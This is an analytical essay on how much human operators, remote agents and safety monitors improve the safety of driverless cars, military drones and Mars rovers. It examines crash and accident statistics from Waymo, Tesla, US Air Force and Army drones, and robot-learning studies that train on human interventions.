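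These request rates are invented, and some cars may have stalled for reasons other than waiting for an agent, since a power cut can also disrupt mobile networks. But the example shows why average demand is a poor basis for deciding how many agents to employ. Waymo plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, which works for a busy Friday evening but not for an unexpected power cut. Extra centres protect the company if one fails, but they don't give it hundreds of spare agents.

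Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can call in more people, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of cars available for rides. Having fewer cars available can keep a gradual rise in requests under control, but it helps much less when cars are already stopped at junctions where the traffic lights are out. Those cars need a way to get through without asking for help, for example by treating the junction as an all-way stop.

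### If nobody answers, or the answer is wrong

The companies reply that their vehicles stay safe even when no one answers. Aurora says a truck that gets no help would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says a car that loses contact with its agents can keep driving until it finds somewhere suitable to pull over. Motional's cars stop and stay stopped, and the company may send someone to collect them.

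Markey's office objects that this assumes a car can always reach a safe stop without guidance. The objection is reasonable, because a car may need help precisely when its software has misinterpreted its surroundings. Before any agent could have answered, the Cruise car dragged a woman along the street while trying to pull over. The office is less persuasive when it treats stopping after a lost connection as proof that the cars depend on their agents. A company might also stop a car because it wants to know where the car is, which is part of Motional's explanation.

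The companies' reply also doesn't cover wrong answers. All seven told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin school bus as evidence against this. One failure doesn't show that the checks are useless, and Waymo's car did wait for the cyclist. But that car could see the cyclist clearly, so it had good grounds to delay following the agent's advice. The car in Austin had asked the agent about something it was unsure of, and if it could reliably tell when the answer to such a question was wrong, it would have had little need to ask.

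A car that stops safely can still put other people at risk if it stops in the wrong place. In July 2026, Walford reports, the head of NHTSA gave developers until the end of the month to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency crews. He cited repeated cases of driverless vehicles entering active emergency scenes and blocking emergency vehicles.

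## Preventing damage and learning from failures

Operators can also protect the robot itself. A military drone can cost more than $20 million, so crashing one is a serious loss even if nobody is hurt. Each time an operator intervenes, developers also learn how the robot fails and often what it should have done instead.

### When saving people costs the robot

The action that protects people usually protects the robot too. A car that brakes for a pedestrian also avoids damage to itself. But an aircraft can't just stop when something breaks, and coming down where it poses the least risk to people may destroy it.

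On January 27, 2014, the generator failed on a Predator B drone patrolling for US Customs and Border Protection. The remote crew couldn't restart the generator and worked out that the batteries would die before the drone got home to Arizona. The route home crossed populated areas. According to Aviation Safety Network, a user-edited database that credits its account to the NTSB, the crew decided to ditch the drone in the Pacific. They took it below the clouds to check for boats and began the final descent.

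At about 600 feet, low voltage reset the drone's communications equipment and cut the link. The drone followed its programmed routine for a lost link and started climbing toward 5,000 feet. When the crew regained control two minutes later, the drone was passing 2,000 feet. They turned it back, stopped the engine and brought the drone down in the sea. The agency then grounded the rest of its drones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Border-surveillance drone makes ‘emergency’ sea landing off San Diego* (2014).

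Climbing is a sensible response to a lost link when the drone is working normally, but not when it is running out of power. The crew understood this and the lost-link routine didn't account for it, which is a good argument for having a crew. But the crew could only control the drone through equipment that ran on the same failing power supply. They also lost little by ditching the drone, because it was unlikely to reach its runway.

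An operator can be good at preventing injuries from a particular failure and still have almost no chance of saving the machine. In August 2025, the engine of an Air Force MQ-9 Reaper drone failed after 19 hours in the air. The drone automatically tried to restart the engine five seconds later and again after about six minutes. Its crew, in South Dakota, tried twice more. A liaison officer then told them to land gently to preserve the aircraft, and they changed the landing site several times to limit the damage and avoid populated areas. The landing gear collapsed on impact. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* records no injuries and a loss of $23.6 million.

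A robot can also kill someone without crashing. In September 2023, contractor Stephanie Cosme walked into the spinning propeller of a parked Reaper during a ground test in California. Air Force Materiel Command said one cause was faulty instruction or training in how to take readings near the aircraft.

Military accident statistics combine these outcomes. A Class A mishap, the most serious kind, involves a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or damage above a cost threshold, so the count depends partly on the drone's price. Army Times reported 271 mishaps involving the Army's small Shadow drones but only one in Class A, because even a total loss usually cost too little to qualify. That one was a midair collision with a C-130 transport plane over Afghanistan, which probably put the most people at risk.

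### How many drone accidents crews cause

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) sorted US military drone accidents by cause for the Federal Aviation Administration. An accident could have several causes, and "human factors" included confusing displays and poor alarms as well as crew mistakes.

| Drone | Who or what lands it | Accidents | Human factors involved | Pilot's landing errors or landing-system failures |
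|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army Hunter | Pilot beside the runway | 32 | 15 (47%) | 7 (22%) |
| Army Shadow | Automatic system | 24 | 5 (21%) | 6 (25%) |
| Navy Pioneer | Pilot beside the runway or ship's net | 239 | 68 (28%) | 46 (19%) |
| Air Force Predator | Pilot in a ground station | 12 | 8 (67%) | 1 (8%) |

*Counts from Williams. Percentages are shares of all accidents for that drone. The Predator figures cover only Class A mishaps.*

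Much of the Predator's high figure comes from the design of its ground station. Pilots complained that the key sequence for the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine. One pilot accidentally erased the aircraft's working memory in flight. Switching off the autopilot meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds. Calling the results human error is accurate in a narrow sense, but it blames the pilot for the designers' mistakes, much as Elish described.

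Other estimates for the Predator, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, vary widely. Robert Herz, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, attributed 71% of its accidents from 2003 to 2006 to human error. Robert Nullmeyer, a research psychologist, found that equipment problems were the main cause from 1997 to 2006, but that people caused 83% of more recent accidents.

The share of accidents caused by crews can rise even if crews aren't getting worse. Suppose equipment causes six accidents a year and crews cause four. If engineers halve the number of accidents caused by equipment, the crews' share rises from 40% to 57%, although they fly as well as before.

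The Army's Shadow is a more worrying case, because its accident rate went up too. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, Koch (2021) reports that human error accounted for 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17% in the previous three years. Annual flying hours had fallen by more than half since 2017, and the rate of mid-severity mishaps had nearly doubled. This fits Bainbridge's point that people lose skills they don't use, although Koch mainly blames poor supervision and training.

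Some of these accidents could happen only because a person had control. After a failure of the automatic landing system damaged one Shadow, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the damaged antenna never received it. The same ground station then took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land. The pending command went to that aircraft, shut off its engine and made it crash. Williams classed this partly as a procedural error, because the crew had skipped checklist items, and partly as a display problem, because nothing clearly showed that the command was still pending.

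Crews have continued to make expensive errors. An inexperienced pilot and an overbearing supervisor lost a $26.1 million Reaper in September 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. Five months later, a pilot who missed a step on the takeoff checklist lost one worth $25.8 million, according to Air Combat Command. Accidents like these contribute to μ, the harm that operators add.

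These percentages don't show whether the drones would do better without a crew, because accident reports record the crashes that crews caused but rarely the ones they prevented. The Predator also couldn't land itself, so without pilots every one would have crashed.

### Landing by hand and by software

In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of procurement, criticised the Air Force for not fitting automatic landing to its Predator drones. The Army had designed its own version of the aircraft, now called the Gray Eagle, to land itself.

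The Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in Class A mishaps, according to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009). The Pentagon attributed 36% of these losses to human error, and 15% of the accidents happened during landing. In Malenic's *Pentagon Raps Air Force For Omitting Auto-Landing Feature On Predator Drones*, Young guessed that automatic landing would have prevented about a sixth of the losses, which would be about 11 aircraft. Since 15% of 65 is only about ten, his guess assumes that automatic landing would have prevented every landing accident.

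The two services are hard to compare because they did so many things differently. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009) explains that the Air Force used officers trained in ordinary aircraft, who flew most of each mission from the United States by satellite. The Army used enlisted specialists with no such experience and stationed them near the fighting. Air & Space Forces Magazine defended the Air Force, saying that no suitable automatic landing system existed for the Predator and that the one on the larger Global Hawk was too heavy. It also said that transmission delay had been a leading cause of landing accidents until the Air Force moved landing crews closer to the runways.

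The claim that the Army's drones were safer because they landed themselves remains unproven. There seem to be no public landing-accident rates for the Gray Eagle and the Predator that count the same events. In 2009, when the Gray Eagle wasn't yet ready for combat, a Pentagon spokesman told reporters he had no Army data for comparison, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Army Times later counted 54 Gray Eagle mishaps from 2011 to 2017, and Koch attributes an average of 41% of the aircraft's mishaps over five years to human error. That looks slightly worse than the Predator's 36%, but Koch includes less serious mishaps.

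The Hunter and Shadow drones are the closest comparison. A Hunter pilot stands beside the runway with a controller like a hobbyist's. When the drone is flying toward the pilot, left and right are reversed, which helps explain the Hunter's seven landing errors. The Shadow's automatic landing system eliminated these errors but failed six times. Landing problems caused a similar share of both drones' accidents. The Shadow's system may still have been much safer per landing, but Williams doesn't give the number of landings.

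The Air Force has since given the Reaper automatic takeoff and landing. Tests completed in October 2020 included landing after a lost link, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*. A remote pilot cannot land the aircraft without that link. But the Reaper still needs a crew for flight safety, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

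Automation can also move human error to an earlier stage. The Global Hawk flies a route that people program before takeoff. On one mission, a software bug put a taxiing speed of 155 knots into the plan, and nobody noticed. When the crew told the aircraft to start taxiing, it accelerated, failed to make a turn and ran off the runway. People who prepare a robot's route have more time to catch errors than a safety driver does, but they need to check the right things.

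### Protecting a rover on Mars

Mars rovers depend on this kind of preparation. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars. If a picture from the rover shows a dangerous rock, a command to stop will arrive at least 40 minutes after the rover took the picture. People therefore plan the drive in advance, set limits on things like tilt and wheel slip, and let the rover drive without an operator. If the rover exceeds a limit, it stops by itself and waits for instructions.

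This works partly because a rover can usually wait safely. If it stops for a day, the mission loses some time, whereas a drone with a dead engine has to come down within minutes. Planners also don't have to stay alert for a rare emergency, because they do their work before the rover moves.

Human operators can still miss a hazard. In spring 2009, NASA's rover Spirit broke through a thin crust and sank into soft sand. Engineers spent months practising escape manoeuvres with a test rover on Earth, but Spirit never got free, and in January 2010 NASA declared it a stationary research station. The crust hid the sand, so faster communications wouldn't have revealed it in advance. They might have let someone stop the wheels sooner once the wheels began to slip, but an onboard check can do that without a person.

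Rovers now do much more of their own navigation. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, photographs the ground ahead and steers around obstacles as it drives. In 2023, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reported that the rover's software had evaluated the terrain for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year. The previous record for distance evaluated by a rover's own software was 2.4 kilometres, which Opportunity reached over 14 years.

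In December 2025, AI also took over part of the planning. Anthropic's Claude analysed images from orbit and chose waypoints for two Perseverance drives, without human route planners, according to NASA. The second drive covered 246 metres. Claude set the route, but the rover's navigation software still decided how to follow it. Before the drives, JPL engineers tested the plan in a simulator and made minor edits, according to the Particle.news summary *NASA Confirms Perseverance’s First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*. NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how rover planners afterwards use a visualisation of the drive to study why the rover chose one path over another. The two successful drives show that the method can work, but they give little evidence of how often it would strand a rover.

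### Turning a rescue into a lesson

Many robots that handle objects learn by copying people. Someone steers the robot through a task repeatedly, and a program called a policy learns to produce similar movements from camera images. These demonstrations mostly show the task going well. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that nobody demonstrated, and its next movement may be worse. To address this, an older training method called DAgger lets the robot run and has an expert supply the right actions for the situations it gets into.

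An operator who steps in is already doing this. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Genie Centurion*, built a training system around such interventions for a two-armed robot made by AgiBot, the company where they work:

1. People demonstrate a task 20 times by remote control, and the researchers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot tries the task while an operator watches. A program called Task Sentinel also checks the camera images to see whether each step is complete. If a step takes too long, the robot pauses and asks for help.
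3. The operator can take over immediately or press a button to rewind the robot through up to three seconds of its own movements.
4. The operator demonstrates the correct movement with virtual reality controllers, then lets the robot continue.
5. The researchers retrain the policy on the parts where the operator was in control, and retrain Task Sentinel on the full recordings. Each round of training takes about 16 hours.
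6. The robot tries again with the new policy, and the cycle repeats until its average score passes 0.9 out of 1.

In one run, the robot put a slice of ham in the wrong place while making a sandwich. Task Sentinel requested help, and the operator rewound the robot, picked up the ham correctly and handed back control. Rewinding returns the robot to an earlier position but doesn't undo changes to its surroundings, such as a broken plate.

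The researchers compared this with ordinary demonstrations and with "adversarial" ones, in which people deliberately introduce difficulties. The table shows each method's scores after 60 recorded runs.

| Task | Ordinary | Adversarial | Genie Centurion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a sandwich | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Inserting a connector | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Heating food in a microwave | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
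| Typing | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

*Task scores from Wang and colleagues, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Averages recalculated from the task scores.*

In the final round, Genie Centurion averaged 0.93, compared with 0.38 for ordinary demonstrations and 0.53 for adversarial ones. The paper gives lower averages for the other two methods, 0.26 and 0.48, which don't match its own task scores, but Genie Centurion has the highest average either way. It also needed only 44.5% as many video frames as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same performance. Each score comes from only ten trials, so its small lead at inserting connectors could be chance, but its lead at typing is too large to dismiss as chance.

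Rewinding sometimes led to worse results. When a sandwich-making robot started with a 20% success rate, it scored 0.69 after training without rewinding and 0.50 after training with it. When the robot started at 80%, it scored 0.84 without rewinding and 0.91 with it. Wang and colleagues think a poor robot benefits from examples of how to recover from its mistakes, while a good one benefits more from examples of how to avoid them.

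The method still takes a lot of human work. When one person looked after two sandwich robots that succeeded 40% of the time, the robots needed intervention in 47% of frames. By the fan-out formula, one person could serve at most about two such robots. When the robots succeeded 80% of the time, they needed intervention in 27% of frames, so one person could serve three or four.

These scores measure whether the robot finished the job, not whether it was safe. But if the same method corrects dangerous failures, it lowers λ for every robot that receives the new policy. This can justify an operator who does slightly more harm than good on the robot they watch. In the earlier invented example, an operator watching a robot with a λ of 0.1 added 0.02 harmful events per 1,000 hours. Across 100 supervised robots, that is two extra events for every 1,000 hours each robot runs. If the resulting data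 cut λ from 0.1 to 0.09 in 1,000 unsupervised robots, it would prevent ten events over the same period. However, people near the supervised robots would bear the extra risk, while others would get most of the benefit.

Robots can also learn by practising on their own. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a model trained on human corrections and the robot's own attempts. The company reported that this training roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks.

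### Failures missing from the data

Developers can also use interventions to teach software when to call for help. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a program to predict failures by labelling the period before each human intervention as a failure. People had to supervise the robots fully in the first round because the program had no interventions to learn from yet.

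The accuracy of the labels depends on the operator's judgment. If the operator misses a failure or has no way of seeing it, the system labels it as ordinary operation, so the program may learn to treat it as normal. If the operator steps in needlessly, as novices sometimes did in Jiang and colleagues' tunnels, the system labels harmless behaviour as a failure.

For the same reason, a drop in the number of interventions is hard to interpret. If an operator's chance of noticing a failure falls from 70% to 35%, the number of recorded failures halves even though the robot hasn't improved.

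Developers can estimate how many failures they are missing by having two people review the same recordings separately. Suppose one finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. If they miss failures independently, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they found 50, so both missed about ten. The true total is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to miss the same subtle failures.

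A robot's data can reveal failures that no reviewer would see. After the Reaper's engine failed in August 2025, investigators had no wreckage to examine, but the flight data showed fuel flow spiking and then dropping. The manufacturer, General Atomics, reproduced the pattern in a laboratory by suddenly closing a fuel valve. From this evidence, none of which required a crew, investigators concluded that a chafed wire had probably closed the valve in flight.

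Investigators may still be unable to explain a failure if the robot is lost. When another Reaper went into the Mediterranean in December 2024, its engine data showed that the propeller had disconnected from the engine. The manufacturer suspected a worn ring in the gearbox, but investigators couldn't confirm the cause because the Air Force never recovered the wreckage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Mishap*.

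## Accident records with and without an operator

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely measure visibility, noticing, time and response separately. A fleet's accident record reflects their combined effect, along with any harm the operators cause. Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, and Tesla ran its Austin robotaxis first with safety monitors and then without them. The fleets differ in much more than who is on board, so comparing their crash rates does not directly test the effect of having an operator.

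### Waymo without drivers

In February 2026, Waymo was claiming 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the average human driver over 127 million driverless miles (Grzelewski, 2026, *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*). By the end of June, it had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and it now claims a 95% reduction.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction |
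|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

*Rates and reductions from Waymo. Crash counts are approximate, calculated from its percentages.*

The 95% reduction is a rough estimate because it is based on only three serious crashes. Allowing for chance in that count, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%, which is large even at the low end.

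The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo takes the human crashes from police records, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault. Location matters a great deal because Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A robot that crashed as often as Phoenix drivers would look 71% safer than San Francisco drivers.

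Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash figure for human drivers to compensate. It doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its advantage over human drivers in those categories. It can't adjust for the time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but an insurance study that it cites suggests this explains little. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Some of its cars run empty, so they have no passengers to injure, but crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The cars also drive only on city roads mapped in advance, a limit that Quartz (2026) mentions and that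 is harder to discount.

### An outside check

Grzelewski quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as writing that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. In July 2026, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, published their own analysis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024.

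The 1,692 reports described only 977 separate incidents. The researchers kept 736 that were real crashes on public roads with the software driving. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes. The comparison is only partly independent because it relies on Waymo's own mileage and crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues also warn that beating human drivers, some of whom are drunk or aggressive, doesn't by itself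 make a fleet safe.

This evidence weakens Zipper's doubt, at least for Waymo on the streets it uses. But both analyses compare a robot with a human driver, and measuring an operator's value requires comparing the same robot with and without an operator. Another 25 of Waymo's crashes in the insurance institute's data happened with a person supervising from inside the car. Waymo publishes its mileage only for driverless operation, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from those 25 crashes. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report supervised and driverless miles separately.

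Their data suggest a limit to how much an operator could help. They judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor to five of the 64 driverless crashes and possibly to five more. An operator who prevented all of these and caused no others would have cut the total by 8% to 16%. An alert driver might also avoid some crashes that other people cause. However, in 13 of the 64, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, which is hard for an operator to prevent.

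### Tesla with monitors on board

Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. It reported 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a monitor present. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reprints Tesla's account of each one.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Someone else's vehicle hit the Tesla | 8 |
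| The Tesla hit an object or a parked vehicle | 6 |
| A remote driver hit an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 |

*Sorted from Tesla's descriptions.*

The Tesla was stopped in six of the eight crashes in the top row. A monitor cannot prevent a crash such as a pedicab clipping the car's mirror at a red light.

The six collisions with objects are more informative about monitors. In one, a tyre had punctured and the car touched a kerb as it pulled over. In the other five, the car hit a chain, a trailer hitch, a utility pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck, at 1 to 18 mph, and the monitor didn't stop it in time. It is difficult to judge a mirror's clearance from the passenger seat or to see a pole behind the car, so the monitors weren't necessarily careless. Both people hurt in the 17 crashes were monitors.

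The best-known figure for this service is one crash every 57,000 miles. Electrek (2026) calculated it by dividing an estimated 800,000 paid miles by an earlier count of 14 crashes. Tesla had reported about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025, and the estimate assumes that the total had reached 800,000 by mid-January, as Fortune (2026) explains. Electrek called the resulting crash rate nearly four times that of human drivers, based on Tesla's own figures for human drivers.

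The estimate is a reasonable first guess, but it has several weaknesses. Paid miles leave out driving between customers, while the 14 crashes include some with no customer on board, so the true rate may be lower. But Tesla counts the San Francisco Bay Area as a robotaxi market (Juurikas 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*). All the crashes were in Austin, so if the 800,000 miles include Bay Area trips, the Austin rate was higher. Because of chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

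The comparison with human drivers is even weaker. Leaving out crashes that other drivers caused would make Tesla look safer than it is, unless the human figure left them out too. But few people would report a clipped mirror, so the human figure must omit many crashes that Tesla had to report.

### Tesla without them

Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. In July its head of AI claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counts six driverless crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA for May and June alone, so the claim depends on not counting those crashes as notable.

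By the end of September there had been 24 driverless crashes, one of which put someone in hospital. Motorhead gives the driverless mileage as nearly two million, or one crash per 83,000 miles, which is better than the one per 57,000 with monitors. But Electrek reported one million unsupervised miles by September, and with 18 crashes up to the end of August, that is one per 56,000 miles. Removing the monitors therefore seems to have either improved the record or made no difference, depending on whose mileage is right. Even the larger gap could easily be chance, with so few crashes on each side.

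There were three crashes in July, nine in August and six in September. The cars were also driving far more, since Tesla's unsupervised total grew by 620,000 miles within weeks, so the count would have risen even if they had been driving as safely as before. Motorhead nevertheless reads the increase as a sign that the cars are getting worse.

### Owners who have to supervise

Tesla also sells driver-assistance software, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, to private owners, who must watch the road and be ready to take over, so each owner is in effect an unpaid safety driver. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) says that Tesla reported 236 crashes involving these systems in July 2026, up from 135 in March. Four of the 236 crashes killed a total of seven people. In Upper Marlboro, Maryland, a Tesla turning left failed to yield to an oncoming motorcycle, and the two people on it and a passenger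 in the car died. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three additional fatal cases.

Motorhead counted 950 such crashes between January and September in which airbags deployed. The number on city streets had nearly tripled in a year. These crashes are ample evidence that supervising drivers don't reliably stop the car in time, but the reports don't include mileage, so we can't tell how often drivers fail.

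The reports also don't show who was driving, and Tesla blacks out the descriptions that would. Tesla must report any crash in which the system was active within 30 seconds of impact, so the list can include crashes in which the owner had already taken over and may have driven badly. Tesla marked the four fatal crashes in July "verified engaged", but Motorhead found the same label on the five robotaxi crashes in which a person was driving remotely.

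Tesla says that cars using Full Self-Driving have far fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead disputes the method. Even if Tesla is right, it is comparing people who drive with the software to people who drive without it. Showing what the person contributes would require data on the same cars with nobody watching, and no company would try that with software that still needs an owner's supervision.

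### Why the records can't settle it

Companies give operators to the robots most likely to crash without them. Suppose new software would crash 20 times per million miles on its own, and an operator prevents half of those crashes. Suppose also that mature software runs without an operator and crashes five times per million miles. An analyst who compared the two fleets would find ten crashes per million miles with operators and five without, and might conclude that operators double the risk, even though they halve it for the new software. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study drugs that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients.

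Differences in speed can also distort the comparison. The Cybercab, which Tesla designed for driverless service, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened during driverless taxi service, none at more than about 5 mph. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Speed is a much likelier reason for those injuries than the operator's presence, but a simple tally would show injuries only in crashes with an operator.

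Roads and equipment differ too. Waymo's cars use lidar and drive in the centers of large cities. Tesla relies on cameras, and its service outside Austin often covers only outlying areas, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*.

Reporting rules have also changed. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report almost any physical contact, and since then it has set a minimum level of damage for most crashes. Electrek compared Tesla's one crash per 62,500 miles with Waymo's one per 98,600, using a raw count of 1,267 Waymo reports. Most of Waymo's driving in that count came under the older, stricter rule, and the insurance institute's researchers found many duplicates in the same database. Tesla's whole robotaxi record falls under the newer rule. The real gap between the companies was therefore probably wider than Electrek's figures suggest, even though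 Tesla had monitors and Waymo didn't. This still compares the two companies' software more than their ways of supervising it.

A company may put a robot on the road only because an operator is there to supervise it. In the invented example, the operator prevents ten crashes per million miles and ten still happen. If the company would otherwise have kept the cars off the road until the software matured, using an operator led to those ten crashes. Uber probably would not have sent its test car through Tempe at night without an operator. A regulator deciding whether to allow supervised testing should count such crashes against it, while a company that will run the robot anyway should consider only how many more crashes would happen without the operator.

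As with the military drones, the crashes that operators prevent rarely appear in the reports. Electrek points out that there is no data on how often Tesla's monitors prevent crashes. The monitors failed to prevent 17 crashes, but they were still very useful if they prevented 50 others in the same months, rather than two.

### A fairer test

A company could isolate the operator's effect by randomly choosing each morning which cars carry a safety driver. All the cars would run the same software on the same streets at the same hours, and the company would count crashes in both groups by the same rule. It would have to count injuries to safety drivers separately, because the cars in the other group don't carry one.

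Tesla came fairly close to running this experiment. For months after January 2026, some of its Austin cars had monitors and others didn't. By August the whole fleet there seemed to be running without them, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Outsiders could learn a good deal if Tesla published both groups' miles and crashes by week, district and software version, although it presumably didn't choose routes at random for the cars without monitors.

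The main obstacle is the number of miles. Suppose the operator-free cars crash *r* times per million miles, and an operator would prevent 30% of those crashes, as in the first invented example of the operator's effect. For the expected difference to reach two standard errors, each group has to drive

4 × (*r* + 0.7*r*) / (0.3*r*)² ≈ 76 / *r*

million miles.

| Outcome | Crashes per million miles without an operator | Miles needed in each group |
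|---|---|---|
| Any crash that Tesla has to report | 12 | 6.3 million |
| Waymo crash worth reporting to the police | 1.28 | 59 million |
| Waymo crash with any injury | 0.67 | 110 million |
| Waymo crash with a serious injury or death | 0.011 | 6.8 billion |

*Tesla's rate uses Motorhead's mileage.*

Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week. At that pace, a test using the whole fleet, with safety drivers in half the cars, would take a little over a year if based on injuries and more than 60 years if based on serious injuries. These times may be optimistic, because if an operator could prevent only 16% of crashes, the upper end of the estimate from the insurance institute's data, each group of cars would need to drive nearly four times as many miles.

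Minor crashes are the most practical measure of whether an operator makes a robot safer, and companies can report them under the same rule whether or not the robot has an operator. They are useless for comparing robots with human drivers, who report very few of them, while in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. But an operator who prevents minor crashes may not be equally good at preventing deaths.

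### Replaying the interventions

A company that doesn't want to run cars without operators can use its logs to estimate how many crashes the operators prevent. Each time an operator steps in, engineers load the scene into a simulator, leave the software in control and see whether the car crashes.

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles with safety drivers, who step in 400 times, and four crashes still happen. In the replays, the software crashes in ten situations where the driver had prevented a crash. One of the four real crashes happened because a driver grabbed the wheel, and the car doesn't crash in the replay. Without drivers, the fleet would have had 4 − 1 + 10 = 13 crashes, so λ, the robot's own failure rate, is 13 per million miles. The operators prevented ten of the 13, which makes *s·n·t·c* about 0.77, and μ, the harm they added, is one per million miles. Comparing two fleets could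 not separate these quantities as clearly.

The result depends on the simulator's accuracy. Nearly 390 of the 400 interventions were unnecessary, and if the simulator wrongly shows a crash in just 1% of those, about four unnecessary interventions will be counted as rescues. The simulated pedestrians and drivers also have to react to the car as real ones would, which is hardest to get right in the last second before a collision. A company also has an interest in the answer, whether it wants to justify its operators or get rid of them.

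Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but the sample includes only situations where human drivers had failed. It therefore leaves out crashes that the software would cause where a person would have had no difficulty, which are the crashes an operator is there to prevent.

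### What a record without deaths can prove

Suppose a fleet has driven *N* miles without a single event of some kind. If the true rate is *r* per mile, and events are independent, the probability of seeing none is e^(−*rN*). This drops to 5% when *rN* is about 3. So with 95% confidence, the rate is no higher than

3 / *N*

Tesla's robotaxis drove 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident. Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* calculates that a human driver would have had a 35% chance of doing the same. That implies one such incident per 360,000 miles of human driving, so Tesla would need about 1.1 million miles without one to show that its robotaxis were safer than human drivers.

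Deaths are much rarer than crashes, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on US roads in 2024. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet's rate is lower, a company would need 250 million miles without a death. Tesla's driverless cars had no reported deaths in nearly two million miles, for which the same calculation gives an upper bound of 150 deaths per 100 million miles. That is 125 times the national rate, so the record is almost no evidence of whether the cars' death rate is above or below it.

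Waymo has driven roughly enough miles to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. The insurance institute's data provide a better benchmark than the national figure, which includes freeways and counts people rather than vehicles. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of its fatal crashes, but it has had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and anywhere from none to three of them could have been fatal.

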